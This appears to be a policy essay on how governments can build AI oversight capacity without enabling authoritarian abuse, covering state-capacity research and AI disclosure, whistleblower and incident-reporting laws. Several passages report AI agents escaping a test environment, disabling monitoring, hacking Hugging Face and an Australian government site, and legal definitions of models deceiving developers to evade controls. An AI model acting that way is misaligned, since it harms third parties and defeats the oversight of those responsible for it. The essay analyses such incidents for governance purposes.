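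Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For instance, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their own systems. They warn that governments that neglect this will end up taking more onerous and less effective action against AI companies. They blame the neglect partly on the number of people who can block a decision in Washington, which makes unilateral action by the president look like the only way to get anything done. But those same people also slow down a president who wants to abuse power.

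Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, compared restrictions in 173 countries between January 2020 and October 2021, using an index that scores measures such as school closures and stay-at-home orders from 0 to 100. Infection and vaccination rates explained only about a third of the variation in strictness. After accounting for both, Redlin found harsher restrictions in poorer countries, in autocracies and in countries with weaker institutions. This fits the idea that less capable states are harsher, though autocracies may be harsh because little prevents them from being so, whatever their capacity. However, Redlin cites work by Ferraresi and colleagues that found milder restrictions in less developed and less stable countries.

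Summan and Nandi (2021), in *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, measured preparedness directly, using a health security score that combines 140 variables. In the first four months of 2020, countries with below-median scores introduced school closures, travel bans or lockdowns an average of 10 days after their first case, compared with 22 days for better-prepared countries. These are raw averages, and the gap between poor and rich countries was almost identical, so poverty rather than poor preparedness may explain the difference. But Redlin, who looked at a longer period, found that poorer countries responded more slowly. Early action can also be moderate. *Containing COVID-19*, another comparison of countries' responses, concluded that early and moderate measures can prevent the need for large-scale lockdowns.

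How governments responded is more informative than these averages. According to Summan and Nandi, South Korea, Singapore and Germany began with intensive testing, contact tracing and quarantine, along with moderate social distancing. Many other countries lacked the laboratories and logistics to do this. A government that could find infected people had less need to confine everyone else, as Winter and Bullock would predict. But contact tracing works because officials know who has met whom, so the gentler response needed more personal information. Similarly, a government that could identify the one customer using a model to plan an attack wouldn't have to cut off all the others, but somebody would first have to look at what customers were doing.

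So preparation probably reduces the need for blunt force in some crises, though it may do so by increasing surveillance. A severe lockdown isn't authoritarian rule if the government lifts it on time and then holds an election. The pandemic evidence can't show whether preparation makes a country safer from its own rulers.

### Five questions to ask about any measure

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the better its justification needs to be. These criteria work well for bans and licences, but they would be less likely to catch a database that restricted nobody and that Congress had properly approved. We need five other questions to judge how useful a measure would be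 to someone who wanted to abuse it.

How easily a government can use a power to coerce people depends partly on whom the power binds. A duty on a handful of large companies with good lawyers is much harder to use against ordinary citizens than a duty on everyone who uses a chatbot.

One difference is whose data the government collects. Records of what journalists ask an AI model might contain a lot that would help someone blackmail or arrest them, while records of what the model can do contain little. AEI, a Washington think tank, published an essay that draws this contrast, recommending early warning systems over "omniscient surveillance".

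If only one agency sees a finding, its officials can bury or misrepresent it. That becomes harder once a court, a legislative committee, an allied government or the public has also seen it.

One test is how many people must cooperate to misuse a capacity, counting only those who can refuse and keep their jobs. Some abuses fail because subordinates refuse. Patel gives the example of the East German border guards who didn't shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall in 1989, and fears that AI systems would do as they were told.

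One test is how easily a power can be reversed. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid US government restrictions on encryption software. The FBI surveillance that grew after terrorists began using dynamite lasted longer. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, under which a power expires unless legislators renew it.

The table compares three measures, one per column. Under the first, a developer sends an agency the results of its safety tests. Under the second, a security agency receives a copy of everything users type into AI models and searches it for signs of an attack. Under the third, a minister orders a developer and its cloud providers to switch off a model immediately.

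| Question | Test report | Monitoring of prompts | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | A few developers | Developers, who hand over the data; all users lose privacy | One developer and its cloud providers; all users lose the model |
| Whose data does it collect? | The company's | Every user's | Almost nobody's |
| Who else sees the result? | Nobody, unless the law says so | Probably nobody | Everyone sees the shutdown, but perhaps not the reasons |
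| How many must cooperate to misuse it? | Several, because harming anyone takes a further power | Very few, if AI does the reading | One to give the order, but the companies must obey |
| How easily can someone reverse it? | The duty can end quickly; leaked secrets stay leaked | The programme can end; copies may survive | Access can return quickly; some damage may last |

The test report is the strongest example of the asymmetry claim. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. An official could leak a company's secrets to a rival, or use the report to find out which models refuse government requests. Both would be harmful, but neither would give the official any direct power over a citizen.

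Monitoring prompts does much worse, although it counts as technical capacity and not as coercive authority. The cost of paying people to read the material used to limit this kind of surveillance. Patel estimates that an AI model could process a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Prompts are mostly short text, so monitoring them would cost far less.

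The law only partly protects Americans' private data. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, pointed out in an interview with Mounk that the US government generally can't collect this data directly without a warrant. But Patel notes that agencies can buy it in bulk from the companies that hold it.

The shutdown order is the most obviously coercive of the three measures, but in some ways it is less dangerous than the monitoring. It doesn't require files on citizens, and nobody can switch off a popular model in secret. Courts, the press and millions of users will all want to know why it happened. So whether a measure builds capacity or coerces people doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Winter and Bullock don't recommend monitoring prompts, so this doesn't refute their list. But a government could call such a programme "capacity-building" and cite their argument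 in its defence.

### Where the questions give unclear answers

Small changes in design can determine whether a system protects people or gives the government power to coerce them. Suppose developers search their own users' prompts and tell the government only about accounts that seem to be building a weapon. This is far better than giving an agency everyone's data, but only while the list of reportable subjects stays short. If officials can add "unlawful protest" to the list without a vote, the design is nearly as dangerous as giving the agency everything. A rule that binds only five companies carries the same risk if an agency can rewrite the definition of which companies it covers.

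Wider access to test results protects against government abuse but may help attackers. A published test report lets outsiders check whether the government is telling the truth about a model. But if the report explains exactly how the model helped a beginner make a virus, attackers could follow the same steps. Showing the full report to a few legislators and publishing a summary would reduce this risk, but the public would then have to trust the legislators.

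Requiring more people to cooperate makes abuse easier to block, but it can also delay a legitimate response. If a judge's approval takes an hour, the delay could be dangerous while a runaway model is copying itself across rented computers, but it would hardly matter for a request for a test report.

How easy a measure should be to reverse depends on whether it mainly restrains officials or mainly serves them. The Biden administration's reporting rule was easy to reverse, and it never took effect because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A duty to keep outsiders informed about dangerous models should be hard to remove, because it is one of the first things a government with something to hide would want to abolish. A power to shut models down, however, should be easy to remove.

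The hardest cases combine several powers. A test report harms almost nobody by itself. If a minister can also order shutdowns, the report can help them shut down only the one dangerous model. But nearly every thorough report contains an alarming sentence, which a dishonest minister could use as a pretext for acting against an unfriendly company.

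## Does a more capable state make authoritarian rule more likely?

A dishonest minister who wants to use a test report against an unfriendly company still needs officials who will carry out the order. Political scientists have long debated whether a state that is good at carrying out decisions is safer or more dangerous for its people. Most of their evidence is about whole states and predates modern AI, but it is still a useful check on Winter and Bullock's claim that a government can get much better at protecting citizens without getting as much better at threatening them.

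### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but he had trouble reaching people who lived far from his court. A modern democracy can tax people's income at source and look up records on almost all of them, yet its leaders don't openly kill their enemies or seize their property.

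Mann combined the two dimensions to get four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Egypt and Rome | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over history, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. If infrastructural power reliably led to despotism, the two should have risen together. Mann suspected that the Nazi and Soviet states gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

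A government's technical capacity to deal with AI is a kind of infrastructural power. Coercive authority is harder to classify. A minister who issues a shutdown order to a company does not have despotic power if a law passed by the legislature allows such orders and a court can overturn them. The same order would be despotic if nobody outside the government could contest it.

This is encouraging for Winter and Bullock, but Mann warned that as a state's reach grows, it makes more binding rules and becomes more likely to have despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal minorities. Democracies have much more power over individuals and weak groups than over dominant ones. That is another reason to prefer measures that bind a few frontier developers to measures that reach every chatbot user.

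### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a weak state is dangerous too, because liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and roughly in balance. They call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Under an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern, people are at the mercy of whoever is strongest locally.

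In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to AGI. (Justin Bullock is not the Bullock who wrote with Winter.) They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control people far more closely, or private groups could gain so much from it that the state lost its legitimacy and ability to govern. They recommend privacy-protecting technology, meaningful human oversight within agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, so that the checks on government grow along with its abilities.

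The corridor fits Winter and Bullock's argument that a weak government can be the more dangerous one, but nobody has measured the corridor's limits. If a supporter of a new AI agency says that the country is drifting towards the absent Leviathan and an opponent says the reverse, neither can use the theory to show who is right.

### What helps democracies survive

Cross-national statistics are more informative. In *State First?* (2020), Andersen and Doucette studied 119 countries between 1789 and 2015, using ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that draws on thousands of country experts. They separated territorial control, the share of its territory that a state effectively governs, from impartial administration, how rigorously and even-handedly its officials apply the law. They then looked at which democracies broke down, counting a country as a democracy if it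 held free and fair elections in which at least half of men could vote.

In one analysis, they tested how well each country's scores in the year of its first transition to democracy predicted what happened afterwards. In the other, they tested whether changes in the scores since that transition predicted breakdown a year later. The table gives their estimates with the full set of controls, which include income and dependence on oil. Each number is the estimated effect of moving from the bottom of the scale to the top.

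| Outcome | Impartial administration | Territorial control |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of breakdown, from scores at the first transition | 5.9 percentage points lower | 2.9 points lower, but could be zero |
| Yearly chance of breakdown, from changes since then | 18.2 points lower | 0.2 points higher, but could be zero |
| Later gain on a democracy index from 0 to 1, from scores at the first transition | 0.30 higher | 0.09 higher, but could be zero |

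Few countries will ever move from one end of the impartiality scale to the other. A more realistic difference of 0.1 at the first transition is associated with a yearly risk of breakdown about 0.6 percentage points lower. This difference matters because it adds up to roughly ten percentage points over 20 years.

Andersen and Doucette found no sign that democracies with more control over their territory broke down more often, as we would expect if a state's greater reach tempted would-be dictators. In several of their simpler models, democracies with more territorial control were more likely to survive, although the effect faded once they added control variables.

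Healthy democracies may simply have more impartial officials, rather than being protected by them. Taking the scores from the first transition helps address this problem, because later democratic experience can't have caused them. Andersen and Doucette also got similar results when they predicted each state's features from its terrain and its pre-industrial rules for inheriting land, although this check is weakened by the possibility that inheritance rules also affect democracy through inequality. There is also evidence that democracy affects administration. Rutgers University's *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows* describes a study of 85 countries from 1996 to 2022, in which the professional civil service began to erode as democratic institutions weakened. Impartial officials probably do protect democracy, but a leader who is already dismantling it can undermine their impartiality.

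Most recent democratic breakdowns have come from elected leaders who gradually weakened the courts, the opposition and other checks, often by legal means. This is the kind of breakdown to worry about when giving a government new tools. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, summarise a 2025 article that Knutsen wrote with Andersen and Skaaning. It found that countries with high administrative capacity, measured by merit-based hiring, impartiality, low corruption and predictable laws, were less likely to lose their democracy to an elected leader, but no less likely to lose it to a coup. Coercive capacity, measured by territorial control and soldiers per head, made no clear difference to either risk.

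I would not take much comfort from that last result. *State Capacity and the Resilience of Electoral Authoritarianism* (Hanson, 2018) points out that armies don't do the day-to-day work of political repression, and that their size depends heavily on whether a country is at war. A small security service with excellent surveillance would hardly show up in a count of soldiers.

### Why impartial officials might matter

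*Meritocratic administration and democratic stability* (Cornell and Lapuente, 2014) argues that hiring officials on merit can help protect democracy. Where many officials lose their jobs if their party loses an election, the government has a strong reason to stay in office by any means and to favour its core supporters. The opposition may anticipate this and act first, for instance by backing a coup. Where officials are hired on merit, the government can't easily replace them, so its opponents have less to fear from losing.

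Cornell and Lapuente mainly compare two periods in Spain. The political system of 1876 to 1936 had a politicised administration and ended in collapse. The transition to democracy that began in 1975 kept a merit-based administration, and the democracy has lasted. Their other example of a politicised administration is Venezuela between 1958 and 1998. Comparing Spain with itself removes many differences of culture and geography, but Spain in 1975 was also far richer and had stable democracies for neighbours. They use the three cases to illustrate their argument, but three cases are too few to prove it.

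The 2025 results support only part of their explanation. If merit-based hiring protected democracy by calming an opposition that might otherwise turn to the army, it should reduce coups, but it apparently doesn't. It seems more likely that professional officials protect democracy by obstructing the elected leader. For example, they can refuse to hand out benefits only to the leader's voters, or insist on applying the tax laws equally.

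### What capacity does for an autocrat

However, a more capable state may help an existing authoritarian ruler stay in power. Andersen, Møller and Skaaning (2014), introducing *The State-Democracy Nexus*, describe the state as an instrument that can stabilise any political regime. If so, capacity built now could later support either a democracy or an authoritarian regime, depending on who is in charge.

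There is good evidence that state capacity helps autocrats. *The Effect of State Capacity on Democratic Transition* (Kuthy, 2011) used hazard models, which estimate how likely a regime is to end at each point given that it has lasted so far, and found that more capable authoritarian regimes were more stable. *How State Capacity Helps Autocrats win Elections* (Seeberg, 2019) found that control over territory through the state apparatus helps autocrats win elections by large majorities because it gives them local agents to rely on. Territorial reach is therefore quite useful to a ruler who has already ended a democracy, even though it has no measurable effect on whether a democracy is endangered in the first place.

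In *The Double-Edged Sword*, Andersson and Teorell (2025) examined 47 autocracies between 1800 and 2012 and found that a stronger state kept individual rulers in office longer but made a transition to democracy more likely. They argue that rivals within the elite can't hope to overthrow a ruler with a strong state by force, so some of them start to support democracy instead. The finding contradicts the view that state capacity stabilizes whichever regime has it.

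In Indonesia, state capacity helped Suharto stay in power for decades but did not save his regime. According to Hanson, Suharto began by repressing opponents while investing in administration and tax collection. The revenue paid for an extensive system of favours in the 1970s and 1980s. Tax offices and welfare programmes helped him reward friends, though they look harmless compared with an army. By the 1990s the administration was good enough for him to seek support by governing well. But he had no plan for the succession, and the regime fell after the financial crisis of 1997.

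Hanson argues that there is no single relationship between state capacity and authoritarian survival, because different rulers need different kinds of capacity. Terrorising the opposition takes money, a strong security service and an administration that follows orders, and corruption can help hold that administration together. A professional bureaucracy that follows rules is poorly suited to this, because it is harder for the ruling party to take over and its staff are less available for electioneering. But it is very useful to a ruler who prefers to win support with growth and good public services.

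This suggests that Winter and Bullock are partly right, for a reason they don't stress. Impartial officials protect democracy more reliably than any other feature of a state, and they are inconvenient for harsher autocrats. A state's reach is more dangerous, because it has not been shown to reliably help democracy survive and it makes ruling easier for an autocrat.

How much reach to build therefore depends on the chance that democracy breaks down and the chance that a resulting dictatorship ends, both of which are hard to estimate. To use invented numbers, suppose a new capability lowers the yearly chance of democratic breakdown from 2% to 1.5%, because it prevents disasters that a demagogue could exploit. Suppose it also helps any dictatorship that does arise to last 30 years instead of 20. Without the capability, each year of democracy carries an expected 0.4 years of later dictatorship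 (2% of 20). With it, the figure is 0.45 (1.5% of 30), so the capability slightly increases the expected time under dictatorship even though it makes breakdown less likely. If Andersson and Teorell are right that strong autocracies democratise sooner, the capability could easily reduce that time instead.

### How much of this applies to a small AI agency?

An office that tests AI models is a tiny part of a state, and hiring some good scientists for it won't noticeably change a country's V-Dem score for impartial administration. The estimates above shouldn't be used to predict how such an office would affect democracy, but they are more useful for deciding how to set one up.

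The evidence suggests that who works at a testing agency, and who can fire them, matters more than how much they know. Testers who are hired on merit and keep their jobs when the government changes have less reason to write the alarming finding a minister wants. An agency staffed with the president's supporters could be just as skilled and much more dangerous. The evidence also suggests setting up these protections early, because the civil service tends to weaken along with democracy, and a leader who intends to abuse power won't add them later.

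Knowledge alone may add less to a state's power than either side of the debate assumes. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which an AI system flagged fraudulent firms to a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. A testing agency could likewise find a dangerous model and have nobody act on the finding. That makes the agency less threatening but also less useful, and getting its findings acted on means connecting it to people who can give orders.

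Hanson notes that some researchers measure a state's capacity by how regularly it takes a census, partly because a census makes citizens "legible", so that officials know who they are and can put them on the tax rolls. A ruling party needs the same legibility to direct benefits to its supporters and withdraw them from everyone else. An archive of everyone's AI prompts would make citizens more legible than any census could.

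The statistics also leave out much of what people fear. A government can harass a company or spy on a minority while still holding free elections, and a study of democratic breakdown would count that country as a success. The broader democracy index covers some of these abuses, such as limits on political organisations, but it would probably not reflect one that affected only a few hundred people. Mann's warning about individuals and minorities is mostly about such abuses, so the survival of democracies with capable states is weak evidence against it.

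The results are also averages over long periods, mostly of ordinary years. In an emergency such as an AI catastrophe, leaders could push aside the officials who normally restrain them. All the results come from states run by people, and if AI systems took over the officials' work, the main protection the studies found might disappear.

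## What should developers have to tell the government before anything goes wrong?

Even impartial officials can't judge a model they know nothing about, and a few companies hold most of the information. A government can use two kinds of rules to make those companies disclose it. Under a transparency requirement, developers must publish information about their models or safety practices, while under a reporting requirement, they must give information to a government body, usually in confidence.

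### Why a government might want both

If developers have to publish their safety frameworks, people outside government can raise possible violations even when no official wants to. In February 2026, about six weeks after California's transparency law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

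Some information, such as what a company plans to train next, is too sensitive to publish. Winter and Bullock therefore want to require both public disclosure and confidential reporting. They want the confidential reports to go mainly to the federal government, because most states can't handle such secrets securely or make much use of them.

Confidential reports can also arrive earlier than public ones. Companies normally publish a safety report when they release a model, which may be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that one of the models involved was still unreleased.

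### The main laws

The table compares four attempts to make developers disclose what they know. The 10^26 threshold refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they disclose, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule under the Defense Production Act | Anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations or holding a very large computing cluster | Plans, security measures and test results, to the Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Act itself | Abandoned |
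| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety frameworks and model reports to the public; risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two groups | The same documents to the public; incident reports to a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, as the governor announced in 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
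| EU Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" that sign it | A safety framework and a report on each model, partly to the European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | In use; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |

The US rule would have given the earliest warning. The version that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to email the department each quarter about any large training run they planned for the next six months. The department would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and what its tests for dangerous abilities had found, including tests for helping with biological weapons, exploiting software flaws and self-replicating.

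Winter and Bullock describe about five companies each sending an occasional email, which leaves out those answers. The department estimated that the rule would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across the companies it covered, of which there were at most 15. If it had covered only five, each would have spent about 1,000 hours, or half of one employee's working year, which is still trivial for companies of this size.

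The companies didn't object to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government had to keep the information secure. The main objection came from conservatives who thought President Biden was misusing the Defense Production Act. That law lets a president collect information about whether American industry can support the national defence, so the department had to present its safety questions partly as questions about military supply, such as whether models would be reliable and secure enough for defence contractors to use.

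President Trump's revocation of the Biden order ended the rule, but the government can still require reports under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department had already used that power in January 2024 to send developers a mandatory survey, and a future president could probably do the same without asking Congress. The act is a poor basis for a reporting duty because one president can end the reports and the next can demand far more of them.

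Under SB 53, a California statute, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are the part of the law most likely to reveal a problem before a model is released.

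SB 53 mostly holds companies to promises they wrote themselves. This means the state doesn't have to write technical rules that would soon be out of date, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for a breach, so the Midas Project could publicise its accusation but couldn't sue OpenAI under the act.

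On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office described the case in terms of older, general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. It is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders to make OpenAI's testing safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September, and that his office said OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had warned the state of anything similar in its quarterly summaries, because the summaries are confidential.

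New York copied much of this. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that its duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped the condition that a model's computing must cost more than $100 million for the law to cover it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. This lets New York correct mistakes faster, but it also makes it easier to extend the law beyond its original purpose.

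The EU Code requires more detail than either state does. A developer has to write a general framework and also document how each model complies with it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties apply whether or not a company signs. Those duties are tied to models rather than to companies, and Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer that updates its model every few weeks may not know when it has to file a new report.

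A company could give a flattering account of itself under any of these laws. Winter and Bullock propose audits as the next step, and California has begun to prepare for them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws from September 2026 that set standards for auditors and bar them from checking their own earlier work. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, though an audit can reduce their legal liability.

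### What employees can add

Companies may also omit information, such as a danger that their engineers have noticed but no formal test has shown. An employee could report what the company left out, but might lose their job or a lot of money by doing so.

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and others weren't illegal.

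SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects covered employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. But Winter and Bullock stress that the act covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. That includes safety testers but probably not an engineer who spots the same danger while training the model.

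Proving retaliation is hard too. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to judge. SB 53 helps employees somewhat because, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, once an employee has made an initial case, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

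The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect far more people, covering current and former employees and contractors in any role. They could report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". Workers who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. Those who won would be entitled to their jobs back and double their lost pay. Workers could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

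However, the bill covers only disclosures to the authorities, to Congress and within the company, so it wouldn't protect someone who went to a newspaper. It only stops contracts from waiving the rights it creates, so a company could probably still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public, a promise Kokotajlo refused to make.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), even though Senator Chuck Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection since August 2026, but those who report a danger that breaks no EU law generally have none.

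Whistleblower protection carries little authoritarian risk. The bill defines AI very broadly, which would be alarming in a law that let officials ban things, but here it mainly protects more people who speak up. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that disgruntled employees could abuse the protection to take trade secrets. But employees could also take their evidence to any member of Congress, including the president's opponents, which would make it harder for a president to hide a dangerous model at a friendly company.

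### How officials could abuse what they learn

The most obvious abuse is leaking a company's secrets to a rival or the press. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing such information, unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. So a president could lawfully publish the secrets of a company that had refused a favour. This worry is plausible because the Pentagon later threatened to use the same law against Anthropic.

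Collecting less information is a better protection against abuse. California asks for summaries of risk assessments, while the federal rule would have required the test results themselves. A vindictive official could do less damage with a summary, but summaries are also less useful to officials preparing for an attack. I think the detailed results are worth collecting, as long as the law has no exception that a president can invoke alone.

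From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year (McGuireWoods, 2025). Nobody yet knows how well this will work. There are so few frontier developers that readers may easily guess which company an entry describes.

Officials could also use disclosures to target a company they dislike. OpenAI has hinted at similar treatment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit "appears to single out" OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This isn't strong evidence of a grudge, because OpenAI's agents did hack another company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* also reports that several attorneys general are investigating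 breaches involving its models, which one politician's hostility wouldn't explain.

The lawsuit does give developers a reason to disclose less. Bonta's complaint cites both OpenAI's announcement that its agents had disabled monitoring and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that had kept similar findings secret would have given prosecutors less to quote. Legislators could weaken that incentive by barring the use of routine safety reports as evidence against the company that filed them, unless it had lied or hidden something. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause doesn't go that far, because it restricts disclosure of the information but not officials' own use of it.

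Separating the people who receive reports from those who bring cases also helps. In California, the reports go to an emergency office under the governor, while an elected attorney general decides whether to sue. Publishing the same kind of document for every developer adds another check, because journalists and rival companies can see whether officials are ignoring one firm's failures while pursuing another's. The Midas Project's complaint is evidence that outsiders read these documents closely, though it doesn't show that they can make a prosecutor act fairly.

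If several governments received the information, it would be harder for any one of them to suppress a warning. From January 2027 California and New York will both receive reports, and the EU already receives some. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

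Congress has also considered replacing the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House draft that would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models. A companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have created federal duties to publish safety information and report incidents. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised FRONTIER Act left stronger state laws in place by December, but Congress had not passed it.

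A single federal system would be simpler for companies than separate state offices, and probably more secure. But if it replaced the state laws entirely, a president could weaken the only agency receiving the reports. A federal law could avoid this by requiring that each report also go to congressional committees, with members of both parties entitled to read it. More readers would make a leak more likely, which is another reason to publish whatever isn't sensitive and keep the confidential part short.

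The abuse that would matter most to ordinary people is a gradual shift from collecting information about models to collecting information about users. The Commerce Department's rule didn't require companies to hand over anyone's prompts. But under the rule, the government's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, and one of those topics was any other information about activities or risks that concerned national security. An official might have argued that this included records of what particular users had asked a model. The rule applied to only a few companies, but through them it could have affected hundreds of millions of people.

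The simplest approach is to give developers a closed list of questions. SB 53 comes close, because the legislature wrote the main disclosure duties into the statute and a state department can only recommend changes each year. New York's rule-writing office has more freedom, so it will be a better test of whether an agency keeps to its original purpose. None of the four instruments sets out to collect users' data, but forbidding officials to ask for it would be a stronger safeguard. Routine reports would lose very little under such a ban, since a developer can describe what a model can do without identifying its users.

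## How does a government learn of an AI incident and respond to it?

Routine reports on what a model can do arrive every few months, but an AI agent can break into a company within days. A government therefore also needs incident reports, which are notices that a defined kind of AI harm or near miss has happened. Australia had no law requiring them in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. OpenAI eventually sent a notice, but no one read it for a day and a half.

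### What developers have to report

Under California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, by helping with a weapon, committing an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control.
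- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under California's first AI safety law, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that must be reported before anyone has suffered harm. If foreign spies stole a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to file an incident report until the theft had led to an injury, although the months before that would be the best time to prepare. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agent that attacked it in July 2026 took about 17,600 actions over four or five days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports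 that the state said this attack also fell below the reporting threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice has a lower threshold for reporting. Developers that sign it must report a serious breach of a model's security, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if nobody is hurt. New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but gives developers much less time to report incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

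| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

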